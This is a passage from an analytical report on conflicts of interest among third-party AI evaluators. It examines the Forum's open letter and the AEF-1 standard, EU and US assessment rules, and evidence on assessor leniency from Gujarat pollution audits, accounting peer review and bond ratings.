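The Forum published its open letter on 18 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for evaluators inside their own firms. More than 100 people signed it at first, and Transluce later counted more than 200. The signatories, all acting in a personal capacity, include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations that evaluate AI. The letter's main demand is that every leading AI company should embed evaluators, so the signatories who run such organisations have an interest in it.

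The letter's conditions on business ties are stricter than AEF-1's clauses on control and disclosure. Under the letter, AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. An ordinary fee is acceptable. Accenture would probably not meet the condition on other commercial business because of its work promoting Anthropic's tools.

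Companies should also embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree with one another or with company staff. This would give outsiders some of the benefit of a second assessor, because they could ask why two teams that saw the same internal data disagreed about a risk. The benefit depends on the teams reaching their conclusions separately, which is harder when they share an office and company contacts.

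The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including to systems, data, physical spaces and private conversations with staff, with exceptions for data that belongs to customers and other third parties. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that access matters for method as well as trust. An auditor of ordinary software can expect to inspect the code, but an AI evaluator's choice of methods depends largely on the access it receives. An evaluator that can only send questions to a finished model cannot check, for instance, whether the developer's internal tests found something worse.

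Evaluators would keep editorial control and could speak to the company's board without going through its managers. They would publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms. The company could ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows where disputes over that list might arise. METR said that Anthropic's redactions limited its reporting of detailed estimates of how quickly the company's AI development was accelerating. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were "commercially sensitive" and could help other companies go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

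Commercial sensitivity is a broader ground for withholding information than the "critical interests in intellectual property" that the letter would protect. Withholding information to avoid helping competitors could count as protecting public safety if faster AI progress is dangerous, but a company could use the same argument to withhold almost anything about its research. The letter does not specify who would settle such a disagreement. McCandlish described METR's work as separate from that of the company's embedded evaluators, so the letter's conditions would not strictly have applied to it.

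The remaining condition is that companies should not retaliate against an evaluator for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need funding that continues after a harsh report and protection against lawsuits. No company has to follow these conditions. The Forum calls for them to become standard and enforceable, and cites AEF-1 as one example of how to write them.

### Objections to AEF-1

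Joe Bak-Coleman's first blog post about the Forum, in November 2026, covered its members' funding and their staff's careers. People involved in the project responded by referring him to AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes AEF-1 as full of loopholes. It also points out that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and that nearly all its 39 references are specific to AI, although medicine and other fields have studied conflicts of interest for decades. The conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one page long.

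Bak-Coleman imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluator with money from their father's charity. The father also invests in the AI company. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

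The clearest case is the question about employment, which asks only whether people work for the developer "simultaneously". Someone who left the company a week earlier can truthfully answer no, as can a former consultant or someone with a job offer. The journal PNAS, by contrast, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman found that a member of METR's team who had recently left OpenAI contributed to a METR report evaluating OpenAI. The report's checklist omitted the person's time at OpenAI. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI listed as a contributor to its published safety report on GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model.

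His most striking case is METR's assessment of Anthropic, during which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. But it disclosed the talks in the disclosure section of its report, which is his source. The talks were also a potential conflict of interest in any ordinary sense, and section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts even if no specific question mentions them. His objection is therefore stronger against the checklist than against the standard as a whole.

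A general duty to report conflicts works only if evaluators recognise a conflict and are willing to report it, whereas a specific question also reminds people who might forget. Adding a period of two or four years to the question would take the Forum very little work. None of the three cases shows that a tie changed a finding.

Disclosure may be too weak a remedy for job talks. American federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in matters that affect a company they are negotiating a job with. A CAISI tester who was talking to Anthropic about a job would normally have to stay out of an evaluation of Anthropic. Under AEF-1, a non-profit's tester in the same position could disclose the talks and stay on the project.

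#### Competitors

Section 2.2 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not mention control by the developer's rivals, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or the reverse, without breaching it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its embedded assessors would include Goodfire, an AI company in which Anthropic had invested in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman makes clear that the announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

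This conflict is unusual because an evaluator partly owned by a competitor has a motive to be harsh, so OpenAI would have more reason to worry about Goodfire's stake than the public would. But a harsh verdict that reflects a rival's interest is no more reliable than a lenient one, and it could lead a company to withhold a safe model or spend its effort on the wrong risk. Two American heart associations that write treatment guidelines count a tie to a competing manufacturer as a relevant conflict of interest. Panel members with such a tie may join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects.

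The September letter fills part of this gap. It bars ownership or governance by "frontier AI companies" in general, so an evaluator that Anthropic controlled could not be embedded at OpenAI. A minority stake without a board seat would probably still be allowed.

#### Relatives, friends and colleagues

AEF-1's wording on families resembles the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) rules for accountants who audit listed companies, which define an auditor's immediate family as a spouse, spousal equivalent and dependants. An auditor is not independent if any of them directly holds shares in the audited company. But the SEC also has a wider category of close family, which adds parents, siblings and adult children. An auditor whose sister controlled the company would not be independent. The sister in Bak-Coleman's example holds founder's shares, so the SEC's rules would probably cover a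 tie that AEF-1's checklist misses.

Friends and colleagues are harder to regulate, because nobody can define a friendship precisely enough for a yes-or-no question. Under METR's own policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes in his first post, staff must write down every potential conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the account would trust the assessment materially less. This test covers friends, former colleagues, siblings and job offers, but it requires people to judge their own conflicts from a stranger's point of view, which they tend to do badly. A policy could use specific questions for ties that are easy to define and METR's test for the rest.

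#### Future access

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot address evaluators' hope of future access. In his example, an evaluator worries that the company will not invite him back if his report is critical. This seems to be the objection a better checklist would help with least, because AEF-1 sets conditions for one evaluation and the pressure comes from a decision the developer will make later.

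Disclosure does not help readers much either, because nearly every evaluator of unreleased models depends on developers for access. The letter's protections against retaliation cover lawsuits and lost funding, but a developer can quietly choose another evaluator next time without giving a reason. Developers may also have good reasons to change evaluators, so an outsider could rarely prove retaliation. The pressure would weaken only if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator.

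#### Donors

In a section title of the second post, Bak-Coleman claims that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The section continues the argument of the first post, which maps links between wealthy investors, AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. Investors put money into both AI companies and charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move between all of them. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, a Forum member, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making charity. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if evaluators of BP and Shell were set up this way.

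He expects the objection that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, because the public has to be able to trust evaluators. That is a fair point about trust, but his map is weaker evidence of actual influence. It shows that the links exist, but for them to influence a finding, a donor would have to care about it and make that known, or the evaluator would have to guess what the donor wanted and act on it.

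AEF-1 could require evaluators to name any donor who provides more than, say, a tenth of the evaluator's income and to report what they know about that donor's holdings. Some donors would object, and some might stop giving. That could push evaluators that depend on donations, such as METR, towards taking fees from AI companies, which is a more direct conflict of interest.

The Forum's members can already draw on parts of a defence, including the general duty in section 2.4 and METR's test of a reasonable outsider, but neither addresses the developer's power to choose its evaluator. Judging by NPR's reporting, the Forum's members seem to recognise this problem. NPR interviewed the Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, among other specialists, and describes evaluators as facing a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess.

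### Cooling-off periods, standard terms and payment

The January 2026 proposal that introduced the AI Assurance Levels contains safeguards that would deal with these objections more directly. It calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and for standard terms of engagement, cooling-off periods and other ways of paying auditors. Its definition of an audit requires deep and secure access to information that companies do not publish.

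Standard terms would help small evaluators most. A developer can negotiate separately with each evaluator and give access to whichever accepts the shortest deadline or the broadest confidentiality clause. If all evaluators used the same contract and enough of them refused to make exceptions, a developer could not get better terms by going elsewhere. AEF-1 could be the basis for such a contract.

A cooling-off period is a fixed interval between working for a company and judging it, in either order. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms and search engines, requires them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and sets a cooling-off period for the auditor. The auditor must not have provided the platform with non-audit services on related matters in the previous 12 months, and must commit not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It also may not audit the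 same platform for more than ten consecutive years or charge a fee that depends on the result. Under similar rules, Accenture could not both evaluate Anthropic and help sell its products if the two kinds of work were closely enough related.

Applying the same idea to individuals would exclude needed expertise in such a small field, because people who have recently left AI companies know best how their systems and safety teams work. A two-year ban might exclude the researcher who would have noticed that a company had left out its most worrying test. Under a compromise based on the heart associations' rule, a recent employee could explain how the company works and suggest tests, but would not help decide the report's conclusions.

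An evaluator paid from a common fund would not depend on any single developer for its income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposed in 2025 that leading AI companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropy had been too unpredictable and small. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, would convene its founding members and provide the initial money.

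If developers paid evaluators from a shared fund, no single developer could punish an evaluator by cancelling its fee. But the developers would still control the fund together, and they share an interest in avoiding alarming findings about AI in general. Other industries have collected evidence on whether the source of payment changes auditors' verdicts.

### European rules on external evaluators

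The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The July 2025 Code of Practice sets out how they can do so. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the duties in the Act apply either way. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since August 2026.

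Signatories of the Code agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip this step if the new model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process. They can also skip it if they searched early, for example through a public call that was open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. A developer that finds no evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception makes sense in a small field, but it gives developers some reason not to search hard.

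The developer chooses the evaluator and normally pays, so the Code is open to the same objections as AEF-1. Its rules for independent researchers who test a model after its release are stronger. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access, including to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate, legally or technically, against researchers who follow certain conditions, such as staying away from confidential user data. This goes further than the September letter, because signatories have accepted the obligation.

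The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, is working out how to tell whether an evaluator is qualified and independent. It presented a proposed scoring system at an online workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be expert in the risk concerned, skilled in evaluation, and free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked for changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, among other things. The AI Office published its responses in October and described them as its current views, which may change.

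This may be the closest that any public authority has come to grading AI evaluators. Financial influence will be difficult to score. Counting every fee as influence would leave hardly any commercial evaluator with a good score, while ignoring fees would omit the most common tie. A scale could distinguish an evaluator that earns 5% of its income from a developer from one that earns 60%, but someone must still set the thresholds. The AI Office chose participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so it presumably consulted some of the organisations it will later score. It could hardly have found the expertise elsewhere, but those organisations had an interest in the result.

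The Act also allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These experts must be independent of every AI developer, not only the one under evaluation, which closes the gap concerning competitors that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. The Commission can use this power when the information it has received is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, so the power does not amount to regular review.

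### American state and federal rules

No American rule gives a public body comparable power to send its own assessors into an AI company. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved, but they can comply by reporting that they used none.

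California's two laws of September 2026 are SB 813, which covers independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates the registry. An earlier version of SB 813 would have given developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries or damage if a designated body had certified their models. Supporters saw the defence as a reason for companies to accept verification without a legal requirement. It would also have made lenient verification more harmful, because a certificate could have defeated the claim of someone injured by a badly tested model.

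The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. The centre is a civil-liberties organisation and a member of the AI Evaluator Forum.

A 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have let members of the public report misconduct by registered auditors. Such reports could expose serious abuses, but most people outside an AI company would never learn that an evaluator had skipped a test or softened a conclusion. Registration also makes it easy for a weak evaluator to look official.

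Lawmakers elsewhere have taken up the subject, in Illinois through SB 315 and in Congress through the proposed FRONTIER AI Act. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026), a survey of American legislation, executive actions and industry plans, points out that there is little agreement on the main risks and that it is notoriously hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure. A law that requires an assessment without dealing with these problems could produce many independent but uninformative reports.

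| Rule | Who chooses the assessor | Is outside assessment compulsory? | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | For signatories, with exceptions | In use, with a scoring system for evaluators in preparation |
| EU AI Act, the Commission's own evaluations | The European Commission | Yes, if the Commission decides to evaluate | In force |
| California SB 53 | The developer | No, but developers must report how far they used it | In force |
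| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A public authority designates IVOs; the registry lists evaluators | Neither law appears to require it | Signed in September 2026 |
| White House accord | The company | No, it is a voluntary pledge | Signed in September 2026 |

Except for the Commission's own evaluations, these rules mostly let the developer and its assessor arrange payment between themselves. The approach developers prefer also lets them decide when an assessment should take place. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm a developer's claims, test them with independent methods, or add expertise, "where appropriate". Under that wording, a company could reasonably decline an assessment because it already has the expertise, even though the case for an independent check would be just as strong.

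### Who would review the evaluators

All these rules depend on someone checking that evaluators follow them. A November 2026 paper on IVOs has one of the more complete designs. Quality checks would be random, so an IVO would not know which of its assessments would be checked. An assessment could end in a pass, a fail or a finding of insufficient evidence. A separate fund would pay IVOs and assign them to developers.

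Who assigns the IVO matters at least as much as who pays it. If developers paid into a fund but still chose their own IVOs, the IVOs would still compete to please them. If the fund chose instead, an IVO would have no reason to expect a mild report to bring it more work with the same company. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access would then be much weaker, although IVO staff might still hope for jobs at the company.

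The fund would have power over IVOs, because any IVO that wanted more work would have reason to please whoever ran it. If the industry had seats on the fund's board, IVOs could again come to depend on the companies they assess, though less visibly. Random assignment among qualified IVOs would reduce this risk but could send a team that specialises in biology to a company whose models mainly pose a hacking risk.

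Random checks are back-checks, and they are harder in AI than in accounting. An inspector who reopens an audit file finds the same invoices the auditor saw. A model can give different answers to the same question, and the developer may have updated it in the meantime, so repeating a test might give a different result even if the evaluator made no mistakes. The inspector would need the evaluator's full records, including the prompts, answers, scoring and model version. For a check to work, the IVO has to keep those records from the start, and the developer has to let the inspector read them.

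The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. It overstates the problem in saying that safety claims about AI rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select, since AISI and CAISI also test models, though they too have relied largely on developers' cooperation. A single body would be simple to run, and an evaluator that lost its accreditation would lose its income at once. But the clearinghouse would have an interest in finding its evaluators competent, because it would have funded the work of any evaluator it found to have failed.

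An older proposal would have AI institutes review audits carried out by other parties. The institutes have technical staff, some with the security clearance to read test details that cannot be published. They also do not compete with commercial evaluators for contracts. But most were set up without regulatory powers, so an evaluator or developer could refuse to hand over its records unless a law required it to.

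Institutes also work alongside the evaluators they would be reviewing. If CAISI reviewed an audit in which Scale AI had used the chemistry benchmark from their partnership, it would partly be judging its own work. Another country's institute could review that audit instead, if the developer and the American government let it see the records.

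## How ties to the reviewed body change verdicts

To find out whether ties like those Bak-Coleman documented change findings, researchers have to compare an assessor's report with the truth, or with what an assessor without the tie would have written. They have done this in a few other industries, including pollution control, accounting, credit rating and factory inspection.

### The gain from a lenient verdict

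Suppose an assessor can either report what she found or shade the verdict in the reviewed body's favour. Let G be what she gains by shading it, such as future contracts or goodwill. Let p be the chance that someone exposes her, and F what exposure would cost her. If she cares only about money, she shades the verdict when

G > p × F

In this invented example, a developer hires an evaluator to grade the risk of a new model. The evidence supports "high", but the developer hopes for "medium". The evaluator would make a $200,000 profit on the next contract, and its managers put their chance of winning it at 90% after a "medium" and 40% after a "high". The milder grade is therefore worth half of $200,000, or $100,000. The developer also owes the evaluator $20,000, which the managers expect to lose in a dispute if the grade is "high". This brings G, the gain from the milder grade, to $120,000. Exposure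 would cost the evaluator other clients worth $1 million, but it has only a 5% chance of happening, so the expected cost is $50,000. The evaluator can therefore expect to come out $70,000 ahead by shading the grade.

Under random assignment, someone other than the developer picks the next evaluator by lot, so a harsh grade has no effect on future contracts and the $100,000 is removed from G. Under pooled payment, the fee comes from a common fund, so the developer has no final instalment to withhold and the $20,000 is removed. Back-checks do not change G but raise p, from an assumed 5% to 20% in the table.

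| Arrangement | Gain from shading (G) | Chance of exposure (p) | Expected cost (p × F) | Does shading pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $120,000 | 5% | $50,000 | Yes, by $70,000 |
| Pooled payment only | $100,000 | 5% | $50,000 | Yes, by $50,000 |
| Random assignment only | $20,000 | 5% | $50,000 | No |
| Back-checks only | $120,000 | 20% | $200,000 | No |
| All three | $0 | 20% | $200,000 | No |

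Pooled payment does little here because the developer still chooses the evaluator. Back-checks appear to have a large effect only because exposure costs the evaluator $1 million. If exposure cost $300,000, the expected cost with back-checks would be $60,000, and shading findings would be profitable again. An oversight body that checks evaluators but never penalises them would probably change little.

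The model is crude because many people would report the truth even when doing so hurts their interests, and others bias their verdicts without noticing. It also assumes the assessor does the work before deciding what to write, but a low-priced assessor may not have done the work at all.

### Leniency in return

In mutual evaluation, the reviewed body usually doesn't pay the assessors. The gain from a mild verdict comes later, when the roles reverse. Assessors may go easy on Japan, for example, because they hope Japanese assessors will do the same for them, or because they fear a harsh review in return.

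This matters more in a small group. If FATF drew five assessors at random from five of its 40 or so members, the country under review would have about a one in eight chance of later helping to review any given assessor's country. In a group of ten, like the International Network, the chance would be more than half.

American accountants dealt with the most direct version of the problem by banning reciprocal reviews, so a firm could not review another firm that had reviewed it. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, found no breach of the ban in 1,001 reviews. The Network would find such a ban hard to follow. If every member received assessors from five others and sent assessors to five others, each would need ten different partners, but only nine are available. Teams drawn from four members would require eight partners each, which would work if every member had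 assessors to spare.

A ban on swaps also does not prevent general leniency. Every member gains if all grades are mild, and the first to grade strictly is the only one resented. FATF's member debate is a weak protection against this, because the members who debate a report are also waiting for their own. Assessors from a body that will never be reviewed, such as the World Bank, have less reason to be lenient. Publishing the evidence behind each grade makes outsiders more likely to notice a generous one. Leaving out grades, as the IAEA does, gives members less to trade, though they can still do each other favours by making mild recommendations.

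Accreditation bodies perhaps have the best protection against lenient reviews, because each body's review covers how well it assesses others. A member that had been lenient would have to defend its leniency at its own review. AI institutes could do the same by including each member's past assessments in the file that its next review team reads.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that incentives change verdicts comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

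The scheme's written rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

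Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test new audit rules in 2009 and 2010. From a sample of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, they chose about half at random to follow the new rules. The research team randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within about ten days. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

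Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 41% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, against 19% of the back-checks. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which makes sense if an auditor found it cheaper to invent a figure just under the limit than to measure a low one.

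Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported about 85% of readings as compliant, while the back-checks found 56%. Under the new rules, that gap shrank from 29 percentage points to about five. False reporting continued, though, with auditors still placing 39% of their particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules. This makes it less likely that the result came only from better auditors signing up for the new scheme. It also counts against the idea, put forward by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, that auditors who are close to their clients cannot be impartial whatever the incentives. The evidence is a little weaker in the smaller sample where each reading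 had a matching back-check, because the effect within firms was still positive but not statistically significant.

#### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and air pollution hardly changed. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

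These results fit together because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, many of which remained over the limit. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over, but it warned of closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore gave the dirtiest plants the strongest reason to cut pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

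#### Several reforms at once

The experiment tested the reforms only as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. One hint about their separate effects is that reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when accuracy pay began. But that comparison was not randomized, and something else might have changed at the same time.

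Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency will keep getting work despite back-checks. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and still report whatever the plant likes, perhaps for a share of the savings. And an auditor chosen at random will still skip measurements if the fee does not cover them. A government that adopted only the cheapest part would be unlikely to get the same results.

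The researchers estimated that the package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, figures they call far from definitive. They observed it for only two years, and the engineering colleges might eventually have started to collude with the auditors they checked.

### Accounting firms that reviewed one another

Unlike the Gujarat auditors, who judged factories, American accounting firms reviewed one another for about 25 years. Theirs is the most useful record for assessors who judge other assessors. Their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, set up a voluntary programme in 1977 after a series of frauds had led members of Congress to demand inspections. Löhlein (2016) recounts in *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* that its members voted against compulsory reviews, then accepted them in a second vote in 1988. By then the SEC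 had threatened to start a government programme instead.

Firms that audited listed companies had a review every three years. The reviewers interviewed staff, read a sample of audit files and published one of four opinions on the firm as a whole. A clean opinion meant they had found no significant weaknesses. An unmodified opinion could list weaknesses that were significant but not serious. A modified opinion reported serious weaknesses, and an adverse opinion very serious ones. The programme produced a graded verdict on each assessor, much as a mutual evaluation of AI institutes would.

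#### Evidence in favour of the reviews

Hilary and Lennox tested whether anyone found these opinions useful. They took the most recent review of each firm, issued between 1997 and 2003, and counted the listed companies that hired or dismissed the firm in the following year. Firms with a clean opinion gained 3.5% in clients on average. Firms with reported weaknesses stayed about level, and firms with a modified or adverse opinion lost 6.8%. Of the 41 firms in this last group, 12 had a net loss of clients and only two had a net gain.

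Clients seem to have learned something from the reviews, rather than just leaving firms already known to be bad. Hilary and Lennox found no link between the opinions and client changes in the year before publication. They also sorted the weaknesses by whether a client could have noticed them without the review, and only the hidden ones predicted client gains and losses. But the sorting was subjective, and three quarters of the firms had no net change in clients, so the result depends on a minority of firms.

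Two further comparisons suggest that the opinions were related to the quality of the firms' work. The 33 firms whose clients' accounts had led to SEC enforcement action were less likely to have a clean opinion, though the SEC may have used the opinions to choose its targets. *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?* (Casterella, Jensen and Knechel, 2009) used private data from a company that insured audit firms against liability, and found that firms with unfavourable opinions tended to overwork their staff and accept risky clients. These data are valuable because the insurer loses money on bad firms, so it has reason to record risk accurately.

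Unlike some other studies, Gunny and Zhang (2007) found no significant link between the quality of audited companies' reported earnings and the peer reviews of 1997 to 2003. They did find a link between earnings quality and the accounting violations that government-backed inspectors later disclosed.

#### Evidence of leniency

Reviewers gave modified opinions to 34 of the 1,001 firms and adverse opinions to seven. Most firms may have been competent, so this 4% rate alone does not prove leniency, but the verdicts also depended on who the reviewer was, which is stronger evidence of it.

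In 914 of the reviews, the reviewed firm had chosen another accounting firm to do the work. Hilary and Lennox found that reviewers were harsher when they competed with the firm under review, meaning that both were national firms or had offices within 50 miles of each other. The effect was weaker but still present at 150 miles. A firm could therefore expect a better opinion by choosing a reviewer from far away. The 14 reviews by teams that the accountants' institute had appointed were also harsher, but 14 is a small sample.

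The competitor finding has two possible explanations, and either makes the opinions harder to rely on. Distant reviewers may have been too lenient, or local ones may have been too severe because they wanted the reviewed firm's clients. If local reviewers had exaggerated, the reviewed firms would presumably have objected, which they had the right to do in a letter to the institute. Hilary and Lennox read all the letters and found no objections, so excessive leniency seems more likely.

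Firms that reviewed other firms also received better opinions than firms that did not. They may simply have been better firms, or reviewers may have treated fellow reviewers more gently. A group of AI institutes would have to worry about the second possibility, since all its members would be reviewers.

Firms also seem to have punished reviewers for bad news. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, found that a firm was significantly more likely to change its reviewer after a modified or adverse opinion. In the model, this corresponds to the assessor losing the contract after a "high". Reviewers could see this happening to others and adjust their opinions, although the study does not show how many did.

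The programme's most famous failure was its review of Arthur Andersen. In December 2001 Deloitte & Touche gave Andersen a clean report. Shortly afterwards Andersen admitted that it had shredded documents about Enron, an energy company it had audited, which had just collapsed in a fraud. Even the strictest reviewer might have missed Andersen's problems, because reviews took place every three years and covered a sample of files. But the timing did much to persuade Congress that accountants could not judge one another.

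### Public inspection after Enron

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) took over checking the firms that audit listed companies. Its inspectors are its own employees, and the audit firms cannot choose them. Listed companies fund it through compulsory fees, and the SEC oversees it. The accounting profession's own Public Oversight Board had been less secure, and the accountants' institute once withdrew the board's funding in a dispute over how much authority the board should have.

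The new system removed most of the ties, but it also published less. The PCAOB lists the faults that its inspectors find in individual audits and gives no overall opinion on the firm. By law it must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes them within 12 months. Lennox and Pittman studied 545 of its reports, 250 of which listed no weaknesses. The number of weaknesses did not predict whether a firm would gain or lose clients. The researchers attributed this difference from peer review to the PCAOB not publishing quality control weaknesses or an overall rating.

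Peer review continued for audits of private companies, but the opinions became less useful to listed companies because they no longer covered audits of listed companies. Many firms left the programme, and those with the worst previous opinions were the most likely to go. Any voluntary review scheme faces this risk, since the members with most to hide have the strongest reason to leave.

Clients' behaviour shows only whether they found the reports useful, not whether the inspections improved the audits. The PCAOB's inspectors did catch some serious failures. In an early sample of 316 reports on small firms, 22 disclosed that the inspection had led a company to correct its published accounts. The PCAOB also used the old peer reviews to decide which firms to inspect first, so it evidently saw some value in their opinions.

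Löhlein reviewed 47 studies of peer review and PCAOB inspection and concluded that both are associated with better audits, but that the research had not settled which was better. Some critics thought the PCAOB had given up expertise to gain independence. Peer reviewers were practising partners and senior managers, whereas the PCAOB's inspectors no longer practised, though they had done so for an average of 12 years.

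### Who pays for bond ratings and factory audits

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay. They originally sold their ratings to investors, but later began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so researchers can compare ratings from the four years when borrowers paid one agency and investors paid the other.

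Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until 1974, when S&P began to charge issuers. Its ratings then rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only on bonds where S&P had more to gain from a generous rating, because it could expect higher fees or because the borrower's credit was weaker. A change in the economy would have affected both agencies, so it cannot easily explain why S&P's ratings caught up with Moody's.

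Higher ratings are not necessarily wrong, since S&P might have been too strict before. Duflo and colleagues cite two relevant later studies. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex mortgage-type securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

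Western brands also use auditors to check working conditions in their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had audited the factory before, and when the factory paid for the audit instead of the brand. Teams with less experience or training and all-male teams also reported fewer violations.

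Familiarity with a factory seems to reduce the number of violations an auditor finds, even allowing for problems fixed since her last visit, because a new auditor would find those fixed too. The returning auditor may like the managers, or she may look where she looked before. A payment fund would not remove this tie, because it involves no money. Rotating auditors would, but it would also lose people who know the site. A short list of violations can also come from an assessor who did not know what to look for, as the findings on training show.

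### What carries over to AI

The studies agree that verdicts tend to be milder when the reviewed body chooses or pays the assessor. Rules about qualifications do not prevent this. Gujarat had compulsory audits, certified auditors and limits on repeat engagements, but its audit reports were still largely false. Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations*. This should produce more audits, but Gujarat's experience suggests that their honesty will depend on who picks the auditor and whether anyone repeats the auditor's work.

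The size of the effect in Gujarat does not carry over to AI evaluation. Gujarat's auditors sold reports for less than the measurements cost, to clients who mostly wanted a document for the regulator. Many AI evaluators are researchers with public reputations, and their ties consist more of access, friendships and career hopes. A payment fund would not remove those ties.

#### Few assessors

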